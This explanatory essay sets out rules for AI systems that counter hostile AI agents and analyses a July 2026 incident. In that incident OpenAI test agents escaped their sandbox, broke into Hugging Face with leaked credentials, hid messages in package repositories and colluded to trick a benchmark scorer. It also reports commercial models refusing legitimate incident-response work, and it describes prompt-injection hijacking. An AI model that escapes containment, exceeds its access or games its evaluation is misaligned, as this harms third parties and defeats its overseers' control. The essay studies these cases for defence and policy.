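# Proportionality and Discrimination Rules for AI Systems That Counter Other AI Agents

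## AI systems that act against other AI agents, and the rules in question

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans actions and carries them out with tools, without a person directing each step. Companies and governments use AI agents to detect and stop intruders in their networks, and some intruders are now AI agents too. Proportionality and discrimination rules concern what a defending agent may do to a hostile one, to the computer the hostile agent runs on, and to the people who depend on that computer.

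In a hypothetical case, the defending agent at a mail-order pharmacy detects an intruder at 2:40 on a Sunday morning using an accountant's login to copy several thousand customer records a minute to a server at a cloud company. Whenever a query fails, a corrected one arrives within a second, which suggests that the intruder is an AI agent. The defending agent can close the connection, cancel the stolen login, let the copying continue but substitute fake records, or send a report to the cloud company. It could also log in to the server and delete everything on it, because the intruder left the server's password in a script on the pharmacy's network. The defending agent can't tell from the pharmacy that a dental clinic rents the server and keeps its appointment book there, or that someone broke into the server a month ago.

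Attackers already commonly use AI agents. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, reports numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate stages of intrusions at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA adds that the agents use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but work faster and against more targets.

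It is less clear how independently defensive systems act. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, described systems that learn what normal activity looks like and contain a threat before people know that anything is wrong. Governments have disclosed no system that independent. In the several government systems found by the survey in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), the AI detects threats and alerts an analyst, who authorises each action. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* reports that most current systems operate under predefined rules and human oversight, while newer ones are moving towards choosing responses themselves. The pharmacy's agent, which chooses freely among five or six responses, is therefore slightly more autonomous than most current systems.

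### The layers of a target

"Stop the hostile agent" is an ambiguous order, because an agent has several parts that often belong to different people. The US guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines an agent as at least one generative model together with "scaffolding", the software that gives the model its tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents. A hostile agent also needs a computer to run on, a network connection and some means of access to the victim. It usually has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it.

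| Layer | Who may own or control it | What acting on it does |
|---|---|---|
| The running agent | Its operator, or an outsider who has hijacked it | Ends this copy; another may start elsewhere |
| Its credentials (the accountant's login) | The organisation that issued them, here the pharmacy | Ends the access; the agent keeps running |
| Its model account | The provider that supplies the model, and the customer who pays, perhaps without knowing of the use | Leaves the agent without a model until it finds another |
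| Its host (the clinic's server) | The cloud company owns the machine; the clinic rents it | Can stop the agent and everything else on the machine |
| The network | Internet companies, on behalf of many customers | Cuts the agent off, possibly along with its neighbours |
| The operator | Nobody: this is a person or an organisation, with legal rights | Arrest, a lawsuit, sanctions or a telephone call |

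Some operators have no model account that a provider could suspend, because they download an openly available model and run it on a private machine.

The login is the only item in the table that the pharmacy clearly has authority over. Cancelling it protects the pharmacy but leaves the agent free to try another company. Acting against the host would have a more lasting effect, but it would also involve the dentist.

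### Four kinds of adversary

Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, asks investigators of a harmful agent to determine whether the behaviour was caused by someone's orders, unexpected autonomous action, a malfunction, or a hijacking. A defender needs to draw much the same distinctions, and also needs a category for agents that no one controls.

The agents in CISA's alert are tools of people who mean to attack. A state can arrest or deter these people, and harm to their own equipment raises few moral difficulties, but they can be hard to find. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a setting in which 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly ninety agents each, and argue that identity, authorship and accountability become much harder to trace under such conditions.

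A hijacked agent is a legitimate one that an outsider has turned to hostile use. The usual method is prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it and wording it so that the model treats it as instructions. A travel agency's booking agent, for example, might read a web page with a hidden command and start probing the pharmacy. The hijacked agent's operator has done nothing hostile and is usually a victim too. Defending agents, including the pharmacy's own, could be hijacked in the same way. *Double Agents* (AI Now Institute, 2026) demonstrates an attack that turns popular agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI against the people using them for defence.

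Some agents attack without being told to. NIST, NSA and CISA call this a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor any adversary directed and that break limits the operator had set. The agencies do not count an action caused by prompt injection as uninstructed, since an adversary gave the instruction. *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases of "rogue" agents. Most of the current debate has to account for the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The operator of such an agent normally wants it stopped as much as the victim does and has better means of stopping it, so telephoning the operator may do more than any counterattack.

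Finally, an agent may have no one in control. Its operator may have lost the ability to shut it down, or may have abandoned it while it still had paid or stolen computing time. That leaves no one in control to contact or to deter with threats of punishment. Such cases are still mostly forecasts. The agent would still run on somebody's computers, though, so their owner would have to be considered.

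At 2:40 in the morning, these adversaries can look exactly alike, each appearing as one login and one stream of queries. The difference between them hardly matters for a response inside the pharmacy's network, since closing the connection is right against all of them. It matters a great deal for a response outside the network, because wiping the machine at the other end might destroy a criminal's equipment or the records of a business that the same criminal has already robbed.

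### The range of responses

Responses run from the barely intrusive to the destructive. In rough order:

1. Blocking: close the connection, cancel the login, isolate the affected machine.
2. Decoys, often called honeypots: set out a false database or false passwords, and watch what the intruder does with them.
3. Wasting the agent's time: answer its requests very slowly, or lead it through an endless series of worthless files. Security engineers call such a trap a tarpit.
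4. Misleading it: feed it false records, or plant text that its model will take as instructions.
5. Asking a provider or host to suspend it: send evidence to a company that has the right to act, and leave the decision there.
6. Entering its host: use a password or a software flaw to get into the computer the agent runs on.
7. Destroying data there: delete the agent, its tools or the stolen records, or make them unreadable.

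Blocking, decoys and delay take place on the defender's own network, while entering the host and destroying data take place outside it. Misleading an agent and sending a request to a provider are harder to classify. The defender can mislead an agent without leaving its own network, but the agent may then act elsewhere on the false information or planted instruction. A request to a provider has effects outside the network, but the provider is entitled to cause them.

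A related technique, the beacon, shows how gradual the crossing can be. A beacon is code placed inside a sensitive file. *Into the Gray Zone* (2016), a report by the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security's US task force on private cyber defence, distinguishes a mild version, which alerts the defender when someone tries to remove the file, from a more aggressive one, which sends back the internet addresses and network configurations of the computers the file passes through. The task force ranked honeypots and tarpits as low-risk and put beacons in the middle, because beacons generally operate outside the defender's network and can cause minor collateral damage or intrude on privacy. Tools at the far end of the range include "white hat" ransomware, which automatically encrypts stolen data on the attacker's computer and is mentioned in a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2018).

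The edge of the network is less clear than it once was because, as the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security pointed out, businesses increasingly keep sensitive data on other companies' infrastructure. If the pharmacy's records are in a rented database, a sensible boundary is the set of systems the pharmacy has a right to administer, wherever the machines are. Baldoni also draws the line by control. Providers could take narrow, reversible measures on systems they control, such as revoking access or suspending execution, within limits that governments set in advance. They would need government authorisation to enter the infrastructure of an adversary or a third country.

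This order ranks responses by how far the defender reaches into other people's property, not by how much harm they do. Suppose the cloud company answers the pharmacy's report by suspending the clinic's whole account. Nobody has broken into anything, but on Monday the dentist cannot see which patients have appointments. Deleting one malicious script from the server would have been more intrusive but less harmful to the clinic. A rule based only on a response's place on the list would get this case wrong, which is a reason to want further tests.

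### Discrimination, necessity and proportionality

Discrimination is the duty to direct a response at the source of the threat and not at bystanders, meaning anyone who did not cause the attack but could be harmed by the response. Ending the one hostile program on the clinic's server would meet this duty, but switching off the whole server would not, because that would also take down the appointment book.

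Necessity is the duty to use a response no more harmful than the threat requires. If cancelling the accountant's login ends the copying, breaking into the server fails this test, no matter how precisely the defending agent chooses its targets once inside.

Proportionality is the duty not to cause harm that is excessive compared with what the response achieves or what it responds to. Suppose the intruder is copying only a list of people who once asked for a catalogue, and only shutting down the clinic's server would stop it. The shutdown would be necessary but disproportionate, because it would close the clinic for a week to protect that list.

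A response has to pass all three tests, and whether it does depends heavily on the defender's aim, such as stopping a theft in progress or recovering what was stolen. Once the records have reached the server, the intruder may have copied them elsewhere, so deleting them there may achieve very little. Even slight harm to the clinic is then hard to justify.

These ideas are most developed in the law of war, where lawyers call discrimination "distinction". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises that law as requiring each attack to distinguish military objectives from civilians, satisfy the rule of proportionality and follow feasible precautions. The treaty text is in articles 51 and 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. These rules do not bind a private defender, such as a pharmacy dealing with a thief. The Tallinn Manual, in which a group of experts set out how international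 law applies to cyber operations, is also mainly about states. Private defenders can still use the reasoning in these sources.

### "Active defence" and "hack-back"

People working on this problem have long borrowed from the military. In the 1970s, the US Army general William DePuy used "active defense" to describe a mobile style of land warfare based on the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. According to the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, the original doctrine allowed counterattacks only within the contested area and aimed them "against the capability, not the adversary". A reasonable first draft of a rule about hostile agents would likewise let a defender disable an agent's ability to do harm in the contested area, but leave its owner to others.

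People in computer security adopted the term and broadened its meaning. In 1999 Conxion, which hosted the World Trade Organization's servers, sent a flood of hostile traffic back to its source. In 2004 Symbiot began selling a platform with graduated responses, from quarantine and honeypots up to reflecting an attack, and published accompanying rules of engagement that invoked necessity and proportionality. The idea of applying those two principles to automated counterattacks is thus more than twenty years old, and it began in material accompanying a product.

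*Private active cyber defense and (international) cyber security* (Broeders, 2021) calls "hack-back" the more provocative label under which Americans debate private active defence. The task force excluded hacking back from active defence, whereas the Carnegie Endowment commentary applies "active defense" to the entire spectrum. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* uses "hack back" for a range of measures from protective to offensive. It is clearest to define active defence broadly, as everything beyond hardening and blocking, and to reserve "hack-back" for entering or damaging a computer outside one's own network without its owner's permission. By these definitions, the pharmacy's false records are active defence, and logging in to the clinic's server is a hack-back even though the intruder left the password exposed.

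### No rule for agents on both sides

No adopted law or binding standard appears to address encounters between AI agents, at least in the United States. There is a fair amount of guidance, but each piece covers only part of the situation. The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary and mainly meant for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them. The practices include coordinating with affected parties, but Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Separate advice from CISA and partner agencies on adopting AI agents, such as limiting an agent's access to sensitive data, is also meant for the organisations that run the agents.

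For organisations that are attacked, CISA's alert recommends naming the people who may carry out containment actions, and approving and testing those actions beforehand. The alert does not discuss action outside an organisation's own network. A White House memorandum of August 2026 covers such action by vetted companies conducting surveillance of foreign criminal groups, and requires written government approval for every operation. Both arrangements have a person deciding at some point. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* finds the same pattern across regulation, liability and AI governance, in which someone observes an incident, weighs the options and authorises a response.

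## Identifying an attacking agent: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Nobody, including OpenAI, worked out that the agents were OpenAI's until a week after their last action. Other models under test have also entered real systems, but in this case both companies have published long accounts, so readers can compare what Hugging Face knew each day with what was actually happening.

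### What each company knew, and when

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company also sells, and a research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments without open access to the internet. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw in the internal service that supplied their software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks, and went looking for them.

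Some Hugging Face users had left login credentials exposed on the internet. The agents collected these and, between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July, used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break into part of its production infrastructure. They copied four private code repositories and gained administrator access to one server cluster. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when its detection system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, linked several alerts together. Rob T. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed. In his summary of it for SANS, a security training institute, he says the early probes were each too weak a signal to trigger an escalation. Hugging Face then drove the agents out. The last agent action it could recover was at 14:14 UTC on the Monday.

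Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July but could not name the model or its operator. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attacker as an autonomous agent system running on either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both guesses were wrong, because OpenAI was running the models in-house and had removed the safeguards itself. One detail did point in the right direction, which was that the software steering the model looked like a security research tool.

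OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had taken any of its data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in its own research network led OpenAI to an ExploitGym run, though nothing yet tied that run to Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored at another company, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the storage account that held the files. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July. A day earlier, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) had attributed the breach only to "an AI agent framework".

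Telephoning the operator first may not stop an attack, because an operator can only call off an agent that it knows to be misbehaving. If Hugging Face had called OpenAI on 14 July and asked whether the agents were OpenAI's, an honest employee would probably have said no, even though the company had had warnings. In late June an alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service to exchange messages, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't have to stop. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) also cites researchers who found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts on Hugging Face and probed the site as early as May. OpenAI describes some activity of this kind on 26 May but says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

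### Whose property the attack passed through

Hugging Face's first disclosure describes "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", controlled through channels that kept moving between public services. Suppose the company had decided on the Sunday to strike back at the source. A sandbox that lasts a few minutes may be gone before a counterattack reaches it, and the cloud company may by then have given its address to another customer. The more durable targets were these:

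- A container, or isolated software environment, at the cloud company Modal. A Modal customer ran a security-testing application there that asked for no password, and the agents took it over as a base for the whole campaign. Wiping it would have destroyed the customer's application. It would also have destroyed the agents' logs, from which Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack.
- An account at a storage service for software packages, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The agents kept stolen credentials and tools there from 9 to 13 July. The account belonged to a user whose credential had leaked earlier, so emptying it could have deleted that user's software along with a clue that later connected the two investigations.
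- The accounts of Hugging Face's own users. One agent found 14 credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Revoking the credentials was enough, and an attack on the people behind them would have been an attack on customers.
- Public services, including text-sharing sites, traffic relays and a site that takes pictures of web pages. Knocking out any of these would have hit everyone else who used it.
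- A public dataset on Hugging Face, through which the agents passed commands and results. Hugging Face could remove this without entering anybody else's computer.
- OpenAI's research network, where the agents actually ran. A strike there would have been an intrusion into a company that had ordered no attack and was able to shut the agents down itself.

A strike on the Modal container might well have worked for a time, because Hugging Face describes it as the agents' control base. But they had other accounts and relays, and the machines running them were out of reach at OpenAI, so they could probably have set up again elsewhere. The customer would have borne the damage in the meantime. (What a defender owes to the owners of misused accounts is a separate matter.)

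It was also easy to mistake whose machine it was. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face updated its account on 29 July to clarify that the agents had not compromised Modal itself, only an application that one of Modal's customers had left open. This update came more than two weeks after the attack, with forensic specialists investigating. A defending agent that had to pick a target in seconds would have had less information.

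### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face acted almost entirely on its own systems. It closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, removed their footholds, revoked the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It reported the attack to law enforcement and hired outside investigators. According to SANS, it also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because responders couldn't tell stray benchmark code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. None of these steps required knowing who the attacker was, and a mistaken one would have harmed mainly Hugging Face and its users.

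One possible exception is the way Hugging Face obtained some of the agents' logs. Its later timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions using logs from the sandbox the agents had attacked from. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the summary, in which Hugging Face writes that it retrieved some of the logs "during our counter-intervention to stop the intrusion" but does not explain how. This was ordinary cooperation if Modal or the customer handed them over, but if Hugging Face's responders entered the container without the customer's permission, it was a hack-back, though a mild one that copied evidence and damaged nothing.

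Hugging Face gave its own AI agents a log of more than 17,000 events, which people would have needed days to work through. Within hours, the agents had produced a timeline, mapped the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Most of the attackers' actions had failed, as Forlini notes, so much of the work was finding the few that mattered.

### Why commercial models refused to help

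Hugging Face had first tried to do this analysis with commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The work meant submitting large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code, and much of it was blocked by the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company.

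The safeguards had faced the same problem as the defender, that of telling an attacker from a legitimate user. A request to explain a piece of malicious code reads the same whoever sends it. Milner and Weinberger, in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have*, argue that the difference between attack and defense often lies in who issues a command, which system they control and what authority they have. The text of a request doesn't establish any of these, and a provider can't find out by asking, because an attacker would also claim to be a responder.

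The refusals soon led to a policy argument. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, mentioned the Hugging Face case while arguing that there is "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion. It said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. This conclusion fits the evidence better, because lifting the limits would have helped Hugging Face's attackers as well as Hugging Face. Providers could instead verify security teams in advance, though Milner and Weinberger concede that no single signal can prove legitimate intent. Until providers can verify them reliably, an organisation whose defending agent depends on a hosted model has to plan for the possibility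 that the model will start refusing requests partway through an attack.

### Levels of attribution

When it disclosed the attack, Hugging Face knew a lot about the machines and accounts involved but almost nothing about the people behind them. These are different levels of attribution, and a defender can reach one without reaching the next.

| Level | Evidence needed | In the July case | Response it could justify |
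|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Connection logs, ideally confirmed by the host | A Modal customer's container, among others | Block it; send the evidence to the host |
| Account | Records of logins and access tokens | Exposed credentials of ordinary users | Revoke the credentials on one's own service; warn the owner and other services |
| Operator | Matching records from both ends, or a provider's customer records | OpenAI, from 20 July | Demand that the operator stop the agent; seek evidence and compensation |
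| Intent | The agent's instructions, its logs and its pattern of behaviour | An attempt to cheat on a test, which nobody had ordered | Decide between cooperation, a lawsuit and a criminal complaint |
| State | Proof that a government ordered or controlled the operator | No sign of one | Diplomatic protest, sanctions or, within legal limits, countermeasures by another state |

Tracing the account to its operator took a week, and neither company could have done it alone. When OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, it concluded only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The server name and the shared storage account were much stronger evidence of a connection. OpenAI could then do much that Hugging Face could not. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders disabled 311 package repositories the agents had used for messages and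 removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. Five days later, the company stopped all training and use of the prototype. Hugging Face also now had someone to hold responsible, and eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* describes its request for the agents' records and for money.

An attacking agent may pursue something its operator did not want, so the intent of each is a separate question. OpenAI wanted test scores, but the agents' conduct at Hugging Face suggests that they were after the test's answers. The only customer content they opened was five datasets whose names and files pointed to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud services was a dry run, which simulates an action without performing it. In *Brief independent investigation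 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research also found agents working together for days to trick the test's scorer.

All this matters for assigning blame, but it had little bearing on how urgently Hugging Face needed the agents out. Relying on it during the attack would have been risky, since a careful thief might also look around for days without breaking anything. An innocent motive also doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law. Schneier on Security asks why prosecutors have not charged the company under the main US anti-hacking statute.

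The same post predicts that there would have been an international crisis if the model had been Chinese and had come from a Chinese company. Governments might plausibly react that way, but a model's origin is weak evidence that a state was responsible. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model, and the victim itself was using the Chinese model involved in these events, GLM-5.2. If a Chinese company had lost control of a test in the same way, that would have identified the operator but not shown whether the Chinese state was involved.

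### False flags and invented evidence

A false flag is evidence that an attacker plants to make someone else look responsible. Nothing published about the July intrusion suggests that the agents tried this, but they left a confusing trail anyway. SANS describes records full of agents' monologues and benchmark code that resembled rootkits, and warns of an adversary that "fabricates evidence at volume, without meaning to". Lee advises rebuilding from clean copies rather than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly imaginary. This is sound advice for recovery, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide whom to hold responsible.

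An attacking agent can easily mislead investigators by writing its notes in Russian or Korean, copying the habits of a known criminal group, or working through a stolen account at the company it wants to incriminate. Such clues deserve little weight because the attacker controls them. The match between Hugging Face and OpenAI was better evidence because it drew on records from both companies. An impostor could have included the name of an OpenAI server in an attack on Hugging Face, but it would have been much harder to also place Hugging Face's stolen credentials in a storage account that OpenAI traced from inside its own network.

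Automatic counterattacks would make false flags more rewarding. If a defending agent strikes at whatever address an attack comes from, someone who wants to damage a hospital only has to attack the defender from a hospital computer. The defender, which is better equipped, then does the damage and takes the blame. A defender can remove most of this incentive by acting outside its own network only when it has some evidence that the attacker could not have planted. Getting that evidence takes time, and in July the attack would have ended first.

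### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

Governments face the same uncertainty and have more dangerous responses available. The US research organisation RAND had run an exercise the year before to test how officials might handle it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour scenario called "Robot Insurgency", in which a total of 50 participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Seven participants were current or former principals, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

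In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The participants discuss what to recommend to the president. The second turn is set a week later, after investigators have established that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories for unknown reasons. The participants reconsider their advice.

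Participants' first-turn plans depended on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue agent, they needed China's rapid help to lock down networks. They saw these plans as mutually exclusive because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its deep cooperation. In every run, several participants called for investment in faster attribution. They also wanted a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

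When participants in the exercise were unsure whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive steps that would themselves be disruptive. This is a reason to agree on limits before a crisis. The exercise is only suggestive evidence about real governments. RAND's analysts identified themes from discussion notes and did not measure how many people preferred each option. They also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, and most of the participants had never held the posts they were playing.

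The participants also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Hugging Face's repairs were no-regret measures. Isolating a data centre is harder to classify this way, because it cuts off every customer inside and might do them serious harm.

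In the second turn, participants in all four runs knew the culprit and wanted to attack the rogue agent, but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area regardless of who owns them. They still did not know which computers they could do without. They suggested that the government develop rules of engagement for such an adversary.

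## What may be done to the owners of hijacked systems

The dental clinic whose server is receiving the pharmacy's records has not attacked anyone. Whoever broke into that server a month ago wronged the clinic as well as the pharmacy, much as the agents of July 2026 misused accounts without their owners' knowledge. But the records are still going to the clinic's server, and some ways of stopping the transfer would seriously harm the clinic. Philosophers have argued about similar cases since the 1970s, usually ones where lives are at stake, and a few have applied the arguments to computers.

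### Liability to defensive harm

Almost everyone except strict pacifists agrees that a victim may sometimes harm a culpable attacker in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) notes that it is surprisingly hard to explain why. The explanation matters because it also determines whom else the victim may harm.

One explanation is liability. McMahan writes in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law* that people become liable to defensive harm when they are morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm to someone else. They forfeit part of their right against harm, so a defender who harms them to stop the threat does not wrong them.

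Liability differs from deserving punishment because it exists only while harming the person would protect somebody. In one of McMahan's examples, a woman maliciously sets a trolley rolling towards five people and stands on a bridge to watch. If toppling her onto the track is the only way to stop the trolley, a rescuer may do it, since she made a death unavoidable. If her plan were certain to fail, she would arguably deserve just as much punishment but would not be liable to any harm.

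The same goes for the criminal behind the pharmacy's intruder. While the intruder is still copying records, the pharmacy does not morally wrong him by crashing his laptop if that would stop the copying. Once he has sold the records, crashing the laptop would only punish him. Denning and Strawser, in *Active Cyber Defense* (2017), likewise class retaliation for a past attack as offence, not defence.

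If the clinic took ordinary care of its server, it is not responsible for the theft and so is not liable to be harmed. Anyone who harms it needs a different justification. The cloud company could appeal to consent, since its contract with the clinic may allow it to suspend a server that is being used for crime. The pharmacy has no such agreement with the clinic, so it would have to argue that harming the clinic is the lesser evil, which for McMahan means that the harm is necessary to prevent a substantially greater one.

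### Innocent threats

Many people will still feel that the clinic's server is a fairer target than an unconnected one, because it is part of the attack. Robert Nozick gave the classic version of this puzzle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You are at the bottom of a well, and someone throws a man down at you. Your body will cushion his fall, but the impact will kill you unless you disintegrate him with a ray gun. Nozick called the falling man an innocent threat. He thought the usual ban on violence against innocent people did not settle such cases, but he did not work out what rule should replace it.

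Thomson (1991) argued in *Self-Defense* that you may use the ray gun. The man will otherwise violate your right not to be killed, so he loses his own right not to be killed by you, whether or not he is at fault. You may not kill an innocent bystander to save yourself, because a bystander is not about to violate anyone's rights. Ford's *Rights-Based Justifications for Self-Defense* defends a related view, that the permission comes from people's moral obligation not to pose a deadly threat to others.

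Michael Otsuka objected in 1994 that a man who can't control his fall no more violates a right than a falling stone does. Otsuka saw no important difference between the falling man and a bystander, since neither is responsible for your danger. He concluded that because killing the bystander is wrong, killing the falling man must be wrong too. McMahan independently reached a similar conclusion the same year.

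If the two cases are equivalent, someone who is sure that you may kill the falling man could conclude that you may kill the bystander as well. Otsuka considers this reply, and Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (2003) argues that it has more force against another of his cases, in which the attacker acts but is not morally responsible. The equivalence alone can't show which intuition to give up, so Otsuka also needs the claim that responsibility is what makes people liable, which Thomson denies.

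Both philosophers who have written at length on hacking back accept the common-sense view that force may be used against an attacker who is not at fault. Lin (2016), in *Ethics of Hacking Back*, points out that police may shoot someone who has been forced to carry a bomb, without first establishing a guilty mind. Himma (2004), in *The Ethics of Tracing Hacker Attacks through the Machines of Innocent Persons*, gives the example of an obviously insane attacker and suggests that hijacked computers also seem to count as "innocent attackers".

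The comparison is loose, though, because the threat comes from the dentist's property and not from her body. A closer case would be a thief driving her stolen car at you. Even Otsuka could let you wreck the car as the lesser evil, since your life matters far more than her car. A theory of innocent threats isn't needed there, but it starts to matter when the stakes on each side are similar, as when one business protects its records at the expense of another's. If Thomson's reasoning extends to property, the pharmacy may direct force at the clinic's server roughly in proportion to the threat, because the server is the source of it. If Otsuka is right, the clinic is still owed the same protection as an unconnected business.

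The clinic's patients are bystanders on either view, and so are any other customers who share the physical machine. So even if Thomson is right, that would not excuse a response that also harms them.

### Narrow and wide proportionality

How much harm is too much depends on whether the person harmed is liable. McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, distinguishes two limits:

- Narrow proportionality limits harm to people who are liable. A defensive act breaks it by inflicting more than the person is liable to suffer. If the only way to avoid a vicious pinch is to kill the pincher, you have to put up with the pinch.
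- Wide proportionality limits harm to people who are not liable. A defensive act breaks it by inflicting more than the lesser-evil justification can support.

Narrow proportionality is more permissive, because the harm to a liable person may exceed the harm prevented. A torturer, for example, can be liable to be killed even if death is worse than the torture. But McMahan (2016) says in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that harm to an innocent person must be "substantially less" than the harm the act prevents. So the pharmacy might be justified in ruining the criminal's $3,000 laptop to save $2,000 worth of records, but not in doing $3,000 of damage to the clinic for the same purpose.

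Someone who justifiably harms an innocent person may also owe them compensation, because the victim had a right against the harm even though something more important overrode it. A person who is liable to be harmed has no claim to compensation.

McMahan adds a limit, proportionality in the aggregate, for cases in which the harm to each liable person is acceptable but the total is too great because there are so many of them. The original examples are about soldiers, but the idea also fits an attack run from 100,000 hijacked machines, each with a slightly negligent owner. Disconnecting one machine for a day might be fair, but disconnecting all 100,000 to save one shop a day's sales would not be.

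Denning and Strawser apply the traditional ethics of war to computers and reach a fairly permissive conclusion. They compare active cyber defence with missile defence such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets over populated areas. The debris may hit people below, but Denning and Strawser think the interceptions are justified because the rockets would do much more damage. They argue that if a defender may impose a small risk of physical injury in such a case, there must be cases in which it may impose a temporary loss of property to stop a cyberattack. Shutting down an innocent person's hijacked computer may be permissible because the effect is brief and falls on property rather than the person, and the defender can pay for the loss afterwards.

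Their main example is the 2011 operation against Coreflood, a network of over two million infected computers. With a court order, the operators of the takedown replaced the criminals' control servers and sent the malicious program on each machine a command to stop. They did not delete the program, partly because deletion might have damaged the computer unexpectedly.

This supports stopping one program and leaving everything else running, but it gives much less support to wiping a server. Deleted data may be unrecoverable, which would make the harm permanent. Denning and Strawser also rely on the traditional doctrine of double effect, which excuses harm to innocent people only when it is an unintended side effect and not the means of achieving the goal. Debris from a rocket is a side effect, but wiping the clinic's server to stop the agent on it uses the destruction of the clinic's property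 as the means. They do allow some intentional damage to civilian property, but only when it is necessary to block a particularly severe attack and its owners are later compensated. The theft of a mailing list would hardly count as such an attack. Denning and Strawser also assume throughout that a government, or a company acting within the law, is carrying out the defence.

### Whether a careless owner loses protection

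If the dentist had ignored eight months of reminders to update the server, they might be partly to blame. Lin compares hijacked computers to a contagious disease, where people who neglect prevention and end up in forced quarantine are partly at fault. Since malware is now a well-known risk, Lin suggests, the owners of hijacked machines may not be "truly 'innocent'" either.

An obvious objection is that this blames the victim. Lin makes the same complaint against several arguments for restraint, such as the argument that a company which hacks back is to blame if the conflict escalates, and he admits that the two positions may be incompatible. Asking whom the carelessness endangers partly reconciles them. A man who leaves his house unlocked mostly endangers his own belongings, but if he leaves a loaded gun on the porch, he endangers the neighbours, and it is fairer to ask him to bear some of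 the burden of protecting them. An unpatched server endangers both its owner and other people.

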